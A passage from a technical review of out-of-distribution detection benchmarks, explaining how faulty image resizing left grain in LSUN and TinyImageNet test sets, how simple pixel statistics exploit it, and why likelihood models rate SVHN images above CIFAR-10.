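Say the means differ by 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and $v$ is 0.01, so the texture typically moves a pixel by about 0.1. The first term is 0.0025 whatever the method. Nearest-neighbour adds 0.02, for a total of 0.0225. Bilinear without antialiasing adds 0.005, for a total of 0.0075, and block averaging adds only 0.0003, for a total of about 0.0028. The nearest-neighbour picture is eight times as rough as the averaged one, although both show the same scene. (With a stretched kernel, neighbouring new pixels share some old pixels, which makes them even more alike. For bilinear the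 texture term falls to about $v/97$, compared with $v/32$ for block averaging.)

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so averaging them removes less variation than a model with independent pixels predicts. A plain wall has almost no variation to remove. The reduction should be largest in pictures with a lot of foliage, carpet or brickwork.

The difference between resizing methods also depends on the reduction factor. TinyImageNet images shrink only from 64 pixels to 32 on each side, so each new pixel replaces a block of four. Nearest-neighbour still keeps all of $v$, but bilinear without antialiasing averages the whole block, as a box filter does. Nearest-neighbour therefore leaves four times the texture variance of a block average, compared with 64 times for LSUN.

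### Stripes that turn into other stripes

Shrinking a photograph can distort regular patterns such as stripes. A 32-pixel grid needs at least two pixels to show one light and one dark band, and those two pixels cover 16 pixels of the original. If a pair of bands is narrower than that, the small picture cannot show the stripes correctly.

Take vertical stripes, perhaps a fence, whose brightness follows a cosine wave that repeats every 9 pixels. Nearest-neighbour sampling reads every eighth column. Each reading falls 8/9 of a cycle after the last, which looks exactly the same as moving back by 1/9 of a cycle:

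$$\cos\frac{2\pi \cdot 8k}{9} = \cos\frac{2\pi k}{9}.$$

The small picture therefore has full-contrast stripes that repeat every 9 new pixels, or 72 old ones. The fence now appears to have pickets eight times as wide, an effect called aliasing. Bilinear resizing without antialiasing keeps 94% of the false stripes' contrast. Block averaging reduces it to 12.5%, and a stretched bilinear kernel to about 1.5%. Parmar and colleagues saw the same ranking when they shrank a drawing of concentric rings. Plain subsampling produced a grid of extra rings absent from the original, the area filter left fainter ones, and the stretched kernels turned the fine outer rings grey.

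Aliasing can make a picture smoother as well as rougher. If black and white columns alternate every pixel, nearest-neighbour reads only columns of one colour and returns a flat patch. If the camera moves by one pixel, the patch flips from black to white, while a block average gives the same mid-grey both times. In a photograph with many kinds of detail, each sampled value depends on exactly where the sampled pixel falls, so the result looks grainy. Because nearest-neighbour reads only one pixel in 64 here, an attacker can change just those pixels and make the small picture show something completely different from the large one.

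### Noise images

Liang and colleagues sampled their two noise sets directly at 32 by 32 pixels, so resizing did not affect them. Every colour value is independent of the others, so the expected squared difference between neighbouring values is twice their variance.

For uniform noise between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12, so the expected squared difference is 1/6, or about 0.17.

Gaussian noise images are made by drawing each colour value from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, then clipping it to the range from 0 to 1. About 31% of the draws fall below 0 and become exactly 0, and another 31% fall above 1 and become exactly 1. The histogram therefore has a large spike at each end instead of a bell shape. In about 23% of pixels, all three colour values are at an extreme, so the pixel is pure black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. After clipping,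 the variance is 0.185 and the expected squared difference between neighbours is 0.37. The maximum for independent values on this scale is 0.5, which occurs when every value is either 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Neighbouring pixels differ much less in photographs than in synthetic noise. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a row of 32 pixels with a single sharp edge from black to white has a mean squared difference of 1/31, or about 0.03, across its 31 pairs of neighbours. Gaussian noise has about the same mean as a row with 11 or 12 such edges. Training code for CIFAR-10 commonly normalizes the images using a standard deviation of about 0.25 for each colour. If neighbouring pixels were unrelated, their expected squared difference would be twice the variance, or about 0.13, which is already lower than the value for uniform noise. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar,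 so the true figure must be well below 0.13.

Averaging would have removed almost all of the difference between neighbouring pixels. If Liang's team had drawn the Gaussian noise at 256 by 256 pixels and averaged each 8 by 8 block, the expected squared difference would have been 0.006, and the images would have been nearly plain grey.

### What went wrong in the released files

The ODIN paper did not name its resizing method, so later researchers had to work out the fault from the files. The first known public report of the fault came nearly three years after the paper.

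The earliest report that the later papers cite is a Twitter post of 6 May 2020 by Jaakko Lehtinen, a coauthor of the StyleGAN2 paper. Zhang reproduces a demonstration from the post in a set of lecture slides, *Analyzing Artifacts in Discriminative and Generative Models*. It compares naive downsampling with downsampling after a blur as the picture shifts to the right, the effect that made the striped patch flip. The demonstration concerns downsampling in general. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a new detector, links it to out-of-distribution (OOD) tests by citing Lehtinen's post as another report of the problem. Parmar's team also thanked Lehtinen and Assaf Shocher for drawing their attention to the resizing issue.

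Tack and colleagues wrote that the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet sets contain artificial noise "produced by broken image operations", but did not say which operation. They made replacement images with torchvision's `Resize`, which antialiases because it wraps Pillow. The replacements looked much more natural, which is consistent with faulty averaging in the original resizing but doesn't identify the method used.

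Two papers in the following year were more specific. Cho, Seol and Lee (2021), in *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection*, attributed the artifacts to aliasing from subsampling, and said that even people found it hard to tell what the damaged pictures showed. The resizing may therefore have hidden some of the new content that detectors were supposed to notice, as well as adding a clue unrelated to content. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, named nearest-neighbour interpolation as the resizing method and described the resulting OOD pictures as coarse and grainy next to the smooth CIFAR ones. They switched to bilinear interpolation for their own benchmark. Neither paper explains how it identified the operation, and the evidence they print is side-by-side pictures.

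Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, came closer to a test. They shrank 10,000 LSUN test photographs using Pillow's nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos methods, and reported that the nearest-neighbour version was the most similar to LSUN (resize). This is good evidence that LSUN (resize) was not made with proper averaging. It is weaker evidence that it was made with nearest-neighbour, because the other three Pillow methods all antialias, and they did not try the bilinear functions in OpenCV or PyTorch, which also leave a lot of grain at this reduction factor.

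Bilinear interpolation without antialiasing halves an image fairly well, so if Liang's team had used it for everything, the TinyImageNet pictures should look fairly clean. Tack's team found artificial noise in both sets, which suggests that Liang's team used nearest-neighbour. However, bicubic without antialiasing would also leave a fair amount of noise at a factor of two, and some bilinear functions align the old and new grids differently from the way described above.

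Anyone with the original LSUN images could probably check whether they were shrunk with nearest-neighbour resampling. This method never creates a new colour, so every pixel in a shrunken image should match a pixel at the corresponding place in the original, unless someone applied lossy compression afterwards. Until someone publishes such a check, nearest-neighbour is the most likely explanation, and it is fairly safe to say that the program did not average enough pixels. iSUN may well have the same fault, since the same team shrank it, but these diagnoses concern LSUN and TinyImageNet.

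### Why CIFAR and SVHN images are smoother

Grain helps a detector only if the in-distribution (ID) images lack it. SVHN images lack it mainly because more than half of the original digits were too small and had to be enlarged, which cannot cause this kind of aliasing. Enlarging a picture smooths it, because interpolation fills the gaps with intermediate values. In the same texture model as before, doubling the size of an image with bilinear interpolation cuts the texture part of the squared neighbour difference from $2v$ to about $0.2v$. The tallest digits had to be shrunk by a factor of up to about 12, and those could carry grain if the program did not average pixels when shrinking them.

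CIFAR pictures started out larger, but their smooth look suggests that 80 Million Tiny Images averaged neighbouring pixels when shrinking them. Tack and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. Their smoothness score, which measures differences between neighbouring pixels, could not separate their antialiased LSUN pictures from CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on CIFAR therefore had almost no pixel-level grain in its training images, while nearly every picture in LSUN (resize) contained it.

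## Simple image statistics used as detectors

With a few lines of code and no neural network, researchers could test whether grain separates the image sets by scoring each image only on the differences between neighbouring pixels. Such a score does not identify objects, since it gives a dog and a kitchen the same value if the two pictures are equally smooth. If it still separates CIFAR-10 from LSUN (resize), then telling those sets apart does not require object recognition, and a network's high AUROC on the pair does not show that it detects new content.

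If a simple score separates two datasets, a high AUROC on that pair can't be taken as evidence that a network recognizes what the images show. But the score doesn't show which cue the network used. The network might ignore grain and reject kitchen images because of their content, and its AUROC could be just as high. A simple score that fails to separate the datasets doesn't prove much either, because a different one might succeed.

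### A model of single pixels

In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Ahmed and Courville tested what they called a trivial baseline on the ODIN sets, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) set. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians (three overlapping bell curves) to the pixel values of each colour channel and used the likelihood of an image as its score. They describe the model in one sentence, and the natural reading is

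$$\log p(x) = \sum_{c}\sum_{i}\log \sum_{k=1}^{3}\pi_{ck}\,\mathcal{N}\big(x_{ci};\,\mu_{ck},\sigma_{ck}^2\big),$$

where $c$ runs over the three colours, $i$ over the pixels and $k$ over the three curves, and $\pi_{ck}$ is the weight of each curve. The model treats every pixel separately, so it has no information about shapes, or even about how a pixel relates to its neighbour.

They reported average precision instead of AUROC. The images are ranked from least to most familiar. For each OOD image, precision is the share of OOD images among all those up to and including that one, and average precision is the mean of these shares. The ten invented scores used earlier to explain AUROC give (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5 + 5/8)/5, or 88.5%. Random guessing gives roughly the share of OOD images in the whole test, about 50% when the two sets are equally large.

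Liang and colleagues had reported nearly the same metric for their DenseNet, so the three methods can go side by side.

| OOD set | Pixel mixture (%) | Softmax baseline (%) | ODIN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 96.8 | 93.8 | 99.1 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 99.0 | 92.4 | 98.5 |
| LSUN (crop) | 58.1 | 93.1 | 97.8 |
| LSUN (resize) | 99.8 | 94.0 | 99.2 |
| iSUN | 99.2 | 93.1 | 98.8 |

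On all three resized sets, the pixel mixture did slightly better than ODIN and much better than the softmax baseline. ODIN had settings tuned on OOD images but, judging by its description, the pixel mixture did not.

These scores are surprisingly high for a model that ignores how pixels are arranged. Shrinking without averaging leaves more very dark and very bright pixels, so the histogram of LSUN (resize) should be somewhat wider than that of a properly shrunk set. But photographs vary a lot in brightness and contrast, so the two sets should overlap more than a score of 99.8% allows. The description is so short that other researchers might not be able to reproduce the exact figures. The black frame, which makes up 272 of the 1,296 pixels in each released file, may also partly explain the score on the TinyImageNet crops.

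The mixture failed only on the LSUN crops. Ahmed and Courville found that most of these images were patches of nearly uniform colour and texture. A model of single pixels assigns a higher likelihood to a flat patch in a common colour than to a typical CIFAR picture, which mixes common and rare values, so it tends to classify such patches as in-distribution.

For the LSUN crops, Ahmed and Courville used a different statistic. They ran an edge detector, which marks places where brightness changes sharply, and scored each image by the total strength of its edges. Flagging images with few edges gave an average precision of about 87.5%. They picked this statistic after looking at the images, which would be unfair if they were proposing a detector, but is fine for showing that an easy cue exists.

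They also tested the pixel mixture on CIFAR-10 alone, holding out one class at a time and treating it as unfamiliar. Average precision over the ten experiments was 11.17%. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 99%, because only about one in ten test images is unfamiliar here and guessing would give about 10%. Still, the model that almost perfectly separated LSUN (resize) from CIFAR-10 was hardly better than guessing when the new images came from CIFAR-10 itself.

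### The smoothness score

Tack and colleagues designed a score specifically for the grain they had noticed in the resized sets. It starts from an image's total variation, the sum of squared differences over all pairs of neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{N}} \big(x^{(i)} - x^{(j)}\big)^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbouring pairs. The smoothness score is the absolute gap between this value and the average over the $M$ training images:

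$$s_{\text{smooth}}(x) = \Big|\,\mathrm{TV}(x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{TV}(x_m)\Big| .$$

A large gap marks an image as unfamiliar, even though high detection scores usually indicate familiar images. The only number needed from the training set is the average.

Two invented grey images, each three pixels by three, show how it works:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.5&0.6\\0.4&0.5&0.6\\0.4&0.5&0.6\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.7&0.5\\0.6&0.4&0.7\\0.3&0.6&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

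Each image has six horizontal and six vertical pairs of neighbours. In $A$, the horizontal pairs differ by 0.1 and the vertical pairs are equal, so the total variation is 6 × 0.1² = 0.06. In $B$, the squared differences add up to 0.36 for the horizontal pairs and 0.34 for the vertical pairs, for a total of 0.70. If the training average is 0.10, the gaps are 0.04 for $A$ and 0.60 for $B$, so by this score the grainy image is far less like the training images. A flat image would have a total variation of 0 and a gap of 0.10. Because the score uses the absolute gap, it can flag images that are too smooth or too rough.

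Tack and colleagues applied it to seven sets, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set. They included their own replacements for the two resized sets, which they made with antialiasing and marked "FIX".

| OOD set | AUROC of the smoothness score (%) |
|---|---|
| LSUN (resize) | 95.70 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 90.53 |
| SVHN | 85.88 |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 66.17 |
| ImageNet (FIX) | 52.76 |
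| CIFAR-100 | 52.14 |
| LSUN (FIX) | 44.13 |

On the two resized sets, this score did better than an ordinary trained classifier. Tack and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and scored images by its top softmax probability, which gave an AUROC of 90.7% on LSUN (resize) and 88.3% on TinyImageNet (resize). A 2018 paper could have reported 95% on LSUN (resize) as a clear advance over the softmax baseline, but a score that uses only the average roughness of CIFAR-10 would have matched it.

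On the replacement sets, the smoothness score performed at about chance. It got 44.13% on LSUN (FIX), slightly below 50%, because those pictures tended to lie slightly closer to CIFAR-10's average roughness than new CIFAR-10 pictures did. Reversing the score would give only 55.87%. The replacements also contain different photographs from the originals, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of resizing. But the different choice of scenes is unlikely to explain a drop from 95.70% to 44.13%, since properly shrunk scenes are about as rough as CIFAR-10 objects.

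Faulty resizing can't account for the 85.88% on SVHN. Its images are mostly enlarged close-ups of digits, so they probably lie well below CIFAR-10's average roughness. The blended images are another case where a low-level cue comes from something other than bad resizing. If a blend averages two unrelated pictures in equal parts, its expected total variation is half the average of theirs, because their pixel differences partly cancel. Repairing the resized sets therefore removes one easy cue from the benchmark and leaves others. (Some researchers have used an image's compressed file size as a score in a similar way.)

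On CIFAR-100, the smoothness score reached 52.14% while the ResNet-18 classifier reached 85.8%, so the classifier must have used something other than overall smoothness. It might have used the new object classes, or some other difference in colour or composition.

Tack and colleagues did not test synthetic noise, but the smoothness score would separate it from CIFAR images almost perfectly. A 32 by 32 colour image has 5,952 pairs of neighbouring values. Using the differences calculated earlier, the total variation is near 1,000 for uniform noise, near 2,200 for Gaussian noise and well under 740 for an average CIFAR image. Under the softmax baseline, the ODIN paper's CIFAR-100 classifier accepted nearly all the Gaussian noise, so it evidently made little use of this cue.

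### Distances between whole sets

In the ODIN paper, Liang and colleagues compared the datasets at the pixel level to explain why some were harder than others. They computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of images. Each pair of images gets a similarity score, close to 1 if their pixel values nearly match and close to 0 if they are far apart. The squared distance is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity across the two. With averages of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.5 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.3. Two samples from the same source should give a value near zero.

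The cropped sets were furthest from CIFAR-100, at 0.43 for LSUN and 0.41 for TinyImageNet. The three resized sets were at distances between 0.088 and 0.12. Liang and colleagues also split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 classes for training (CIFAR-80) and 20 as the OOD set (CIFAR-20), so that the OOD images had new classes but came from the same source. The next table lists distances from CIFAR-80 and ODIN's FPR95 for two networks trained on it.

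| OOD set | Distance from CIFAR-80 | FPR95, DenseNet (%) | FPR95, Wide ResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (crop) | 0.43 | 20.9 | 45.5 |
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 0.40 | 22.7 | 46.7 |
| LSUN (resize) | 0.120 | 45.9 | 49.0 |
| iSUN | 0.116 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 0.095 | 46.3 | 48.8 |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.057 | 81.1 | 78.3 |

Datasets further from CIFAR-80 were easier to detect. Liang and colleagues found this unsurprising, since similar images should be harder to tell apart. Detectors that responded to pixel-level differences between datasets should also produce this pattern, because the distance is calculated without a network or class labels. But content and processing vary together in these datasets, so the correlation can't show which explanation is right.

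It also rests on only six sets, which form three clusters (crops, resized images and CIFAR-20). Within the resized cluster, the distances don't predict the error. For the Wide ResNet, the crops were only a few points easier than the resized images, although they were more than three times as far away. The only pattern that holds for both networks is the large gap between CIFAR-20 and the other sets.

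The black frame may have increased the crops' distances from CIFAR, because it makes the crops more like one another and less like CIFAR images. Liang and colleagues don't explain how they compared 36-pixel crops with 32-pixel CIFAR images, so the frame may or may not have been present in the comparison.

This measure is also not very sensitive to grain. In the earlier texture example, sampling without averaging left texture with a variance of 0.01, which raised the squared difference between neighbouring pixels about eightfold. The squared difference between two unrelated CIFAR pictures is about 0.125 per colour value, so adding that texture to one of them raises it by only 8%. LSUN (resize) could therefore be fairly close to CIFAR-100 by maximum mean discrepancy and still be easy to separate by smoothness.

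### Recognizing which dataset an image comes from

Separating CIFAR-10 from LSUN is similar to a task that computer-vision researchers had studied years earlier, naming the dataset an image came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple linear classifier to do this for twelve datasets, including the Tiny Images collection from which CIFAR was drawn, with 1,000 training images from each. They described the images with fairly crude features, such as a 32 by 32 thumbnail or counts of local edge patterns. The best classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

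Much of this came from differences in content, since some datasets contained mostly scenes and others single objects. To reduce that difference, Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing. The most recognizable cars still differed in content, with side views in one dataset and racing cars in another. So matching the object class isn't enough to make two datasets interchangeable, even without artifacts from poor resizing.

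Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with modern networks and three large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. Their network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a control, Liu and He split one collection randomly into three parts, and accuracy on new images fell to chance.

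Liu and He argued that low-level traces were not the main reason the network could identify an image's dataset so accurately. They retrained and tested it on images altered by colour changes, noise, blur or lower resolution. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 81% for most of these changes, and was 68.4% when they reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They also found that the features the network learned from this task were somewhat useful for recognizing objects. A linear classifier using them reached 27.7% accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 6.7% for features from an untrained network.

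Those alterations may not erase all traces of an image's original size. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, April 2026) points out that the three collections differ in typical resolution. Resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels enlarges a 100-pixel image and shrinks a 640-pixel one, and the two operations leave different fine texture.

In one of several tests, researchers trained networks to identify which dataset an image came from, then showed them 1,000 artificial textures at each of two sizes. One network, ConvNeXt V2, assigned 808 of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp, where that size is common, and 510 of the 640-pixel textures to CC, where that size is common. The textures contained no objects or scenes, so their size must have influenced the answers.

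Next, they trained networks on what they called residual images. They shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original size, and subtracted one version from the other, leaving only what the resizing had changed.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures (%) | Accuracy on residuals (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 84.21 | 88.46 | 4.25 |
| EfficientViT | 85.01 | 88.87 | 3.86 |
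| MViTv2 | 86.53 | 89.37 | 2.84 |

All three networks did better with the residuals than with the pictures. This is strong evidence that resizing traces are enough to identify these datasets, though the residuals still contain some image content. Shrinking a photograph removes its finest detail, so the residual keeps some of the photograph's outlines and textures.

Shrinking the images to 112 pixels and then enlarging them to 224 cut ConvNeXt V2's accuracy from 84.21% to 70.91%. However, this resizing removes real detail as well as processing traces, and the remaining accuracy is about twice chance. Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped the images by features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels to represent what pictures show, and matched the groups to the datasets. Accuracy was only 46.95%, which they took as a sign that the datasets differ little in content. But a linear classifier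 using the same features reached 66.91%, so the features contain more information about the source dataset than the grouping captured. Some of that information is probably about content, but the split between content and processing is unsettled.

Giving all images the same final size doesn't erase the differences left by how they reached that size, which matters for the CIFAR tests. But naming an image's dataset is easier than OOD detection, because the network trains on examples from every source. An ordinary CIFAR classifier isn't trained on LSUN images, so nothing in its training rewards learning what sets them apart. Yu and Aizawa's detector was closer to the dataset-naming task, since its training included the test images.

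## Likelihood models and the CIFAR-10 versus SVHN pair

Low-level differences between datasets can also make a detector fail. Likelihood models are neural networks that learn how probable images are and need no class labels. In 2018, researchers found that likelihood models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher probability to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's pictures. The house numbers are mostly smoother than the CIFAR-10 pictures.

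### How a likelihood model scores an image

A likelihood model assigns a probability density, $p(x)$, to every possible image. Training raises the average of $\log p(x)$ over the training images. The density must add up to one over all images, so it can't be high everywhere. Low likelihood therefore seemed a natural sign of novelty, as Christopher Bishop had proposed in 1994. A model that concentrates its probability on animals and vehicles should assign almost none to house numbers.

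PixelCNN++ goes through an image in a fixed order and predicts each colour value from the ones before it:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_d \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}).$$

*Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) explains that a value gets a high probability when the model's best guess is close to it and the model spreads little probability over other values.

Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers $z = f(x)$ through reversible steps. Training pushes these numbers to look like draws from a standard normal distribution, and the likelihood is

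$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term is high when the numbers in $z$ are close to zero. The second measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Without the second term, the network could get the highest possible score by mapping every image to zero.

Papers usually report bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of colour values, 3,072 for a 32 by 32 image. A lower number means a more likely image.

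### House numbers beat the training set

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN.

| Training set | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of a single colour | 0.589 |
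| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |

The gap between new CIFAR-10 images and SVHN images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image, so the density of an SVHN image is on average about $2^{3300}$ times higher. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other kinds of likelihood model, and with Glow on other pairs, such as celebrity faces versus SVHN. Averaging five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing.

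The reversal depends on which dataset the model trains on. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports an AUROC of 5.5% for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and 99.1% with the two datasets swapped. An AUROC of 5.5% means the score separates the datasets very well, but in the wrong order. The same low-level difference can produce a near-perfect result or a near-total failure, depending on whether the OOD images are smoother or rougher than the ID images.

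Grain from faulty resizing should lower an image's likelihood, so a likelihood detector trained on CIFAR-10 should detect LSUN (resize) more easily because of its grain. The detector fails on SVHN because the images are smooth.

### Lower variance

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the reversal by the means and variances of the pixels. The idea is easiest to see with a single pixel. Fit a Gaussian with variance $s$ to the training values and measure every value $x$ from the mean. The log density is

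$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s) - \frac{x^2}{2s}.$$

The average of $x^2$ is $s$ for the training data, so the last term averages $-1/2$. For test data with the same mean and a smaller variance $t$, it averages $-t/(2s)$. The test data therefore gain

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{t}{s}\right)$$

nats per dimension (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). If $t/s$ is 0.6, the gain is 0.2 nats, which looks negligible. Over 3,072 dimensions it comes to about 614 nats.

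Nalisnick and colleagues approximated Glow's log density near the mean image by its slope and curvature. They assumed that the two datasets have equal means, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Under this assumption, the estimated difference in average log likelihood depends only on the curvature multiplied by the difference in variances. They also built a version of Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image. Its curvature is negative for almost any setting of the weights, so the dataset with the smaller variance should get the higher likelihood. SVHN's variance is smaller in all three colours, and this version did give SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10.

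This explains the direction of the gap better than its size. The published variances give $t/s$ values of 0.80, 0.89 and 0.79 for the three colours. With these values, the one-pixel formula predicts a total gain of 267 nats, but the measured gap for ordinary Glow is about 2,289 nats. The training images lie on average half a nat per dimension below the fitted Gaussian's peak, or 1,536 nats in total, so no test set could beat them by more than that, even if the Gaussian includes correlations between pixels. A fitted Gaussian therefore can't reproduce the gap measured for ordinary Glow.

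Nalisnick and colleagues also reduced the contrast of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving every pixel towards mid-grey, and the likelihoods rose as they had predicted. But lowering the contrast also shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the experiment can't show whether the likelihoods rose because of lower variance or greater smoothness.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

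Kirichenko and colleagues found that the flows' layers mostly predict pixels from nearby pixels. A typical layer leaves half the pixels unchanged and uses them to predict the other half. It subtracts the prediction and multiplies the error by a factor $e^s$, where the network computes $s$ from the unchanged pixels. A larger $s$ increases the stretching term, but it also pushes the numbers in $z$ away from zero, which lowers the likelihood. A large $s$ therefore raises the overall likelihood only where the network predicts well.

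Suppose the error is typically 0.02 in a patch of plain wall and 0.1 in a patch of grass, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The network can multiply the first by 50 and the second by 10, so that both come out at about 1. Both then incur the same penalty, but $s$ is 3.9 for the wall and 2.3 for the grass, so each wall pixel adds 1.6 nats more. On this account, the measured gap of 0.75 nats per colour value requires only that errors on SVHN are about half as large as on CIFAR-10.

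The layers predicted pixels about as well on unfamiliar datasets as on the training set, because neighbouring pixels are similar in nearly all pictures. *Shaken, and Stirred* similarly reports that a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10 predicted SVHN pixels with less error than CIFAR-10 pixels.

If this explanation is right, a flow that can't use neighbouring pixels should do better. Kirichenko and colleagues changed which pixels each layer predicts, and separately squeezed the predicting network through a narrow bottleneck. With either change, a flow trained on clothing pictures scored them above handwritten digits, reversing the original order. For a flow trained on celebrity faces, the same changes narrowed the gap but left SVHN slightly ahead. They also trained a flow on features from an ImageNet classifier instead of on pixels, which raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 versus SVHN from 6.0% to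 73.3%. However, those features carry information from ImageNet's labels that the pixel models never had.

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) argued in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions* that likelihood depends mostly on low-level features shared by all natural images, and that a convolutional network learns these features from any image dataset. Models trained on different datasets should then rank images in nearly the same order. The researchers trained Glow separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, and the rank correlation between any two models' likelihoods was above 0.96. Even a model trained on SVHN's house numbers therefore ranks images much as a CIFAR-10 model does, which explains why the failure occurs in only one direction.

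Schirrmeister and colleagues tested the role of content by combining the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the Fourier phases of another. The Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different widths. The amplitudes give the strength of each wave, and the phases give its position. To a person, the combined image looks much more like the one that supplied the phases. But its likelihood correlated at over 0.8 with that of images sharing its amplitudes, and at less than 0.05 with that of images sharing its phases. This is probably the clearest evidence that what a picture shows has little influence on its likelihood under Glow.

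Diffusion models, a newer kind of model that generates pictures by removing noise step by step, have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity strongly affects their likelihoods and proposes a correction for it.

### Subtracting what all images share

The Glow model trained on SVHN used 2.057 bits per dimension to encode unseen SVHN images, and the one trained on CIFAR-10 used 2.389. Training on SVHN therefore lowered the figure by only 0.33 bits, much less than the 1.075-bit gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN images under the CIFAR-10-trained model. Comparing the two models' likelihoods for the same image could cancel the larger, generic part of the likelihood and leave the smaller part that depends on the training set.

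Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a second "background" model with the same design on damaged copies of the training images. They replaced a random share of the pixel values, usually 10 to 20%, to destroy objects while keeping general statistics. The detection score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\theta}(x) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x),$$

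where $p_\theta$ is the ordinary model and $p_{\theta_0}$ the background model. If both handle backgrounds equally well, that part cancels. With PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 versus SVHN, AUROC rose from 9.5% to 93.1%. Ren and colleagues chose the settings using grey versions of CIFAR-10 pictures as practice OOD images, and tested no other pair of colour datasets.

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, replaced the background model with an ordinary file compressor. They first confirmed that simplicity raises likelihood. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, enlarged the results to their original size, and found that the likelihood rose as the blocks grew. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed file size and likelihood was −0.90 or stronger. Their score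 subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$, in bits per dimension, from the model's own bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

Here $D$ is the number of colour values, and a higher $S$ indicates a less familiar image. A compressor that uses $n$ bits to encode an image implicitly assigns it a probability of $2^{-n}$, so $S$ is also a likelihood ratio.

In an invented example, a CIFAR-10 picture takes 3.5 bits under the model and 5.0 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.4. $S$ is then −1.5 for the picture and −1.0 for the house number, so the house number now looks less familiar. The order reverses because the house number takes 1.6 fewer bits than the picture under the compressor but only 1.1 fewer under the model. This could happen because the model is especially good at CIFAR-10 pictures, as Serrà and colleagues intended, or because simplicity lowers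 the compressor's bit count more than the model's. In the second case, $S$ would only flag simple images.

The next table gives their AUROC figures for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The "file size" column gives the results of flagging images with large compressed files, without using a model.

| OOD set | Likelihood (%) | File size (%) | Corrected score $S$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.3 | 7.7 | 95.0 |
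| Traffic signs | 60.9 | 35.6 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
| TinyImageNet, bilinear resizing | 66.3 | 54.8 | 71.6 |
| Uniform noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

SVHN went from the worst result to one of the best, but CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet stayed far behind. File size hardly separates these two sets from CIFAR-10, so the correction had little low-level difference to use or remove. On SVHN, flagging small files instead of large ones would give an AUROC of 92.3%, almost as high as the corrected score, and the smoothness score reached 85.9%. A high AUROC on SVHN is therefore weak evidence that a corrected score responds to content.

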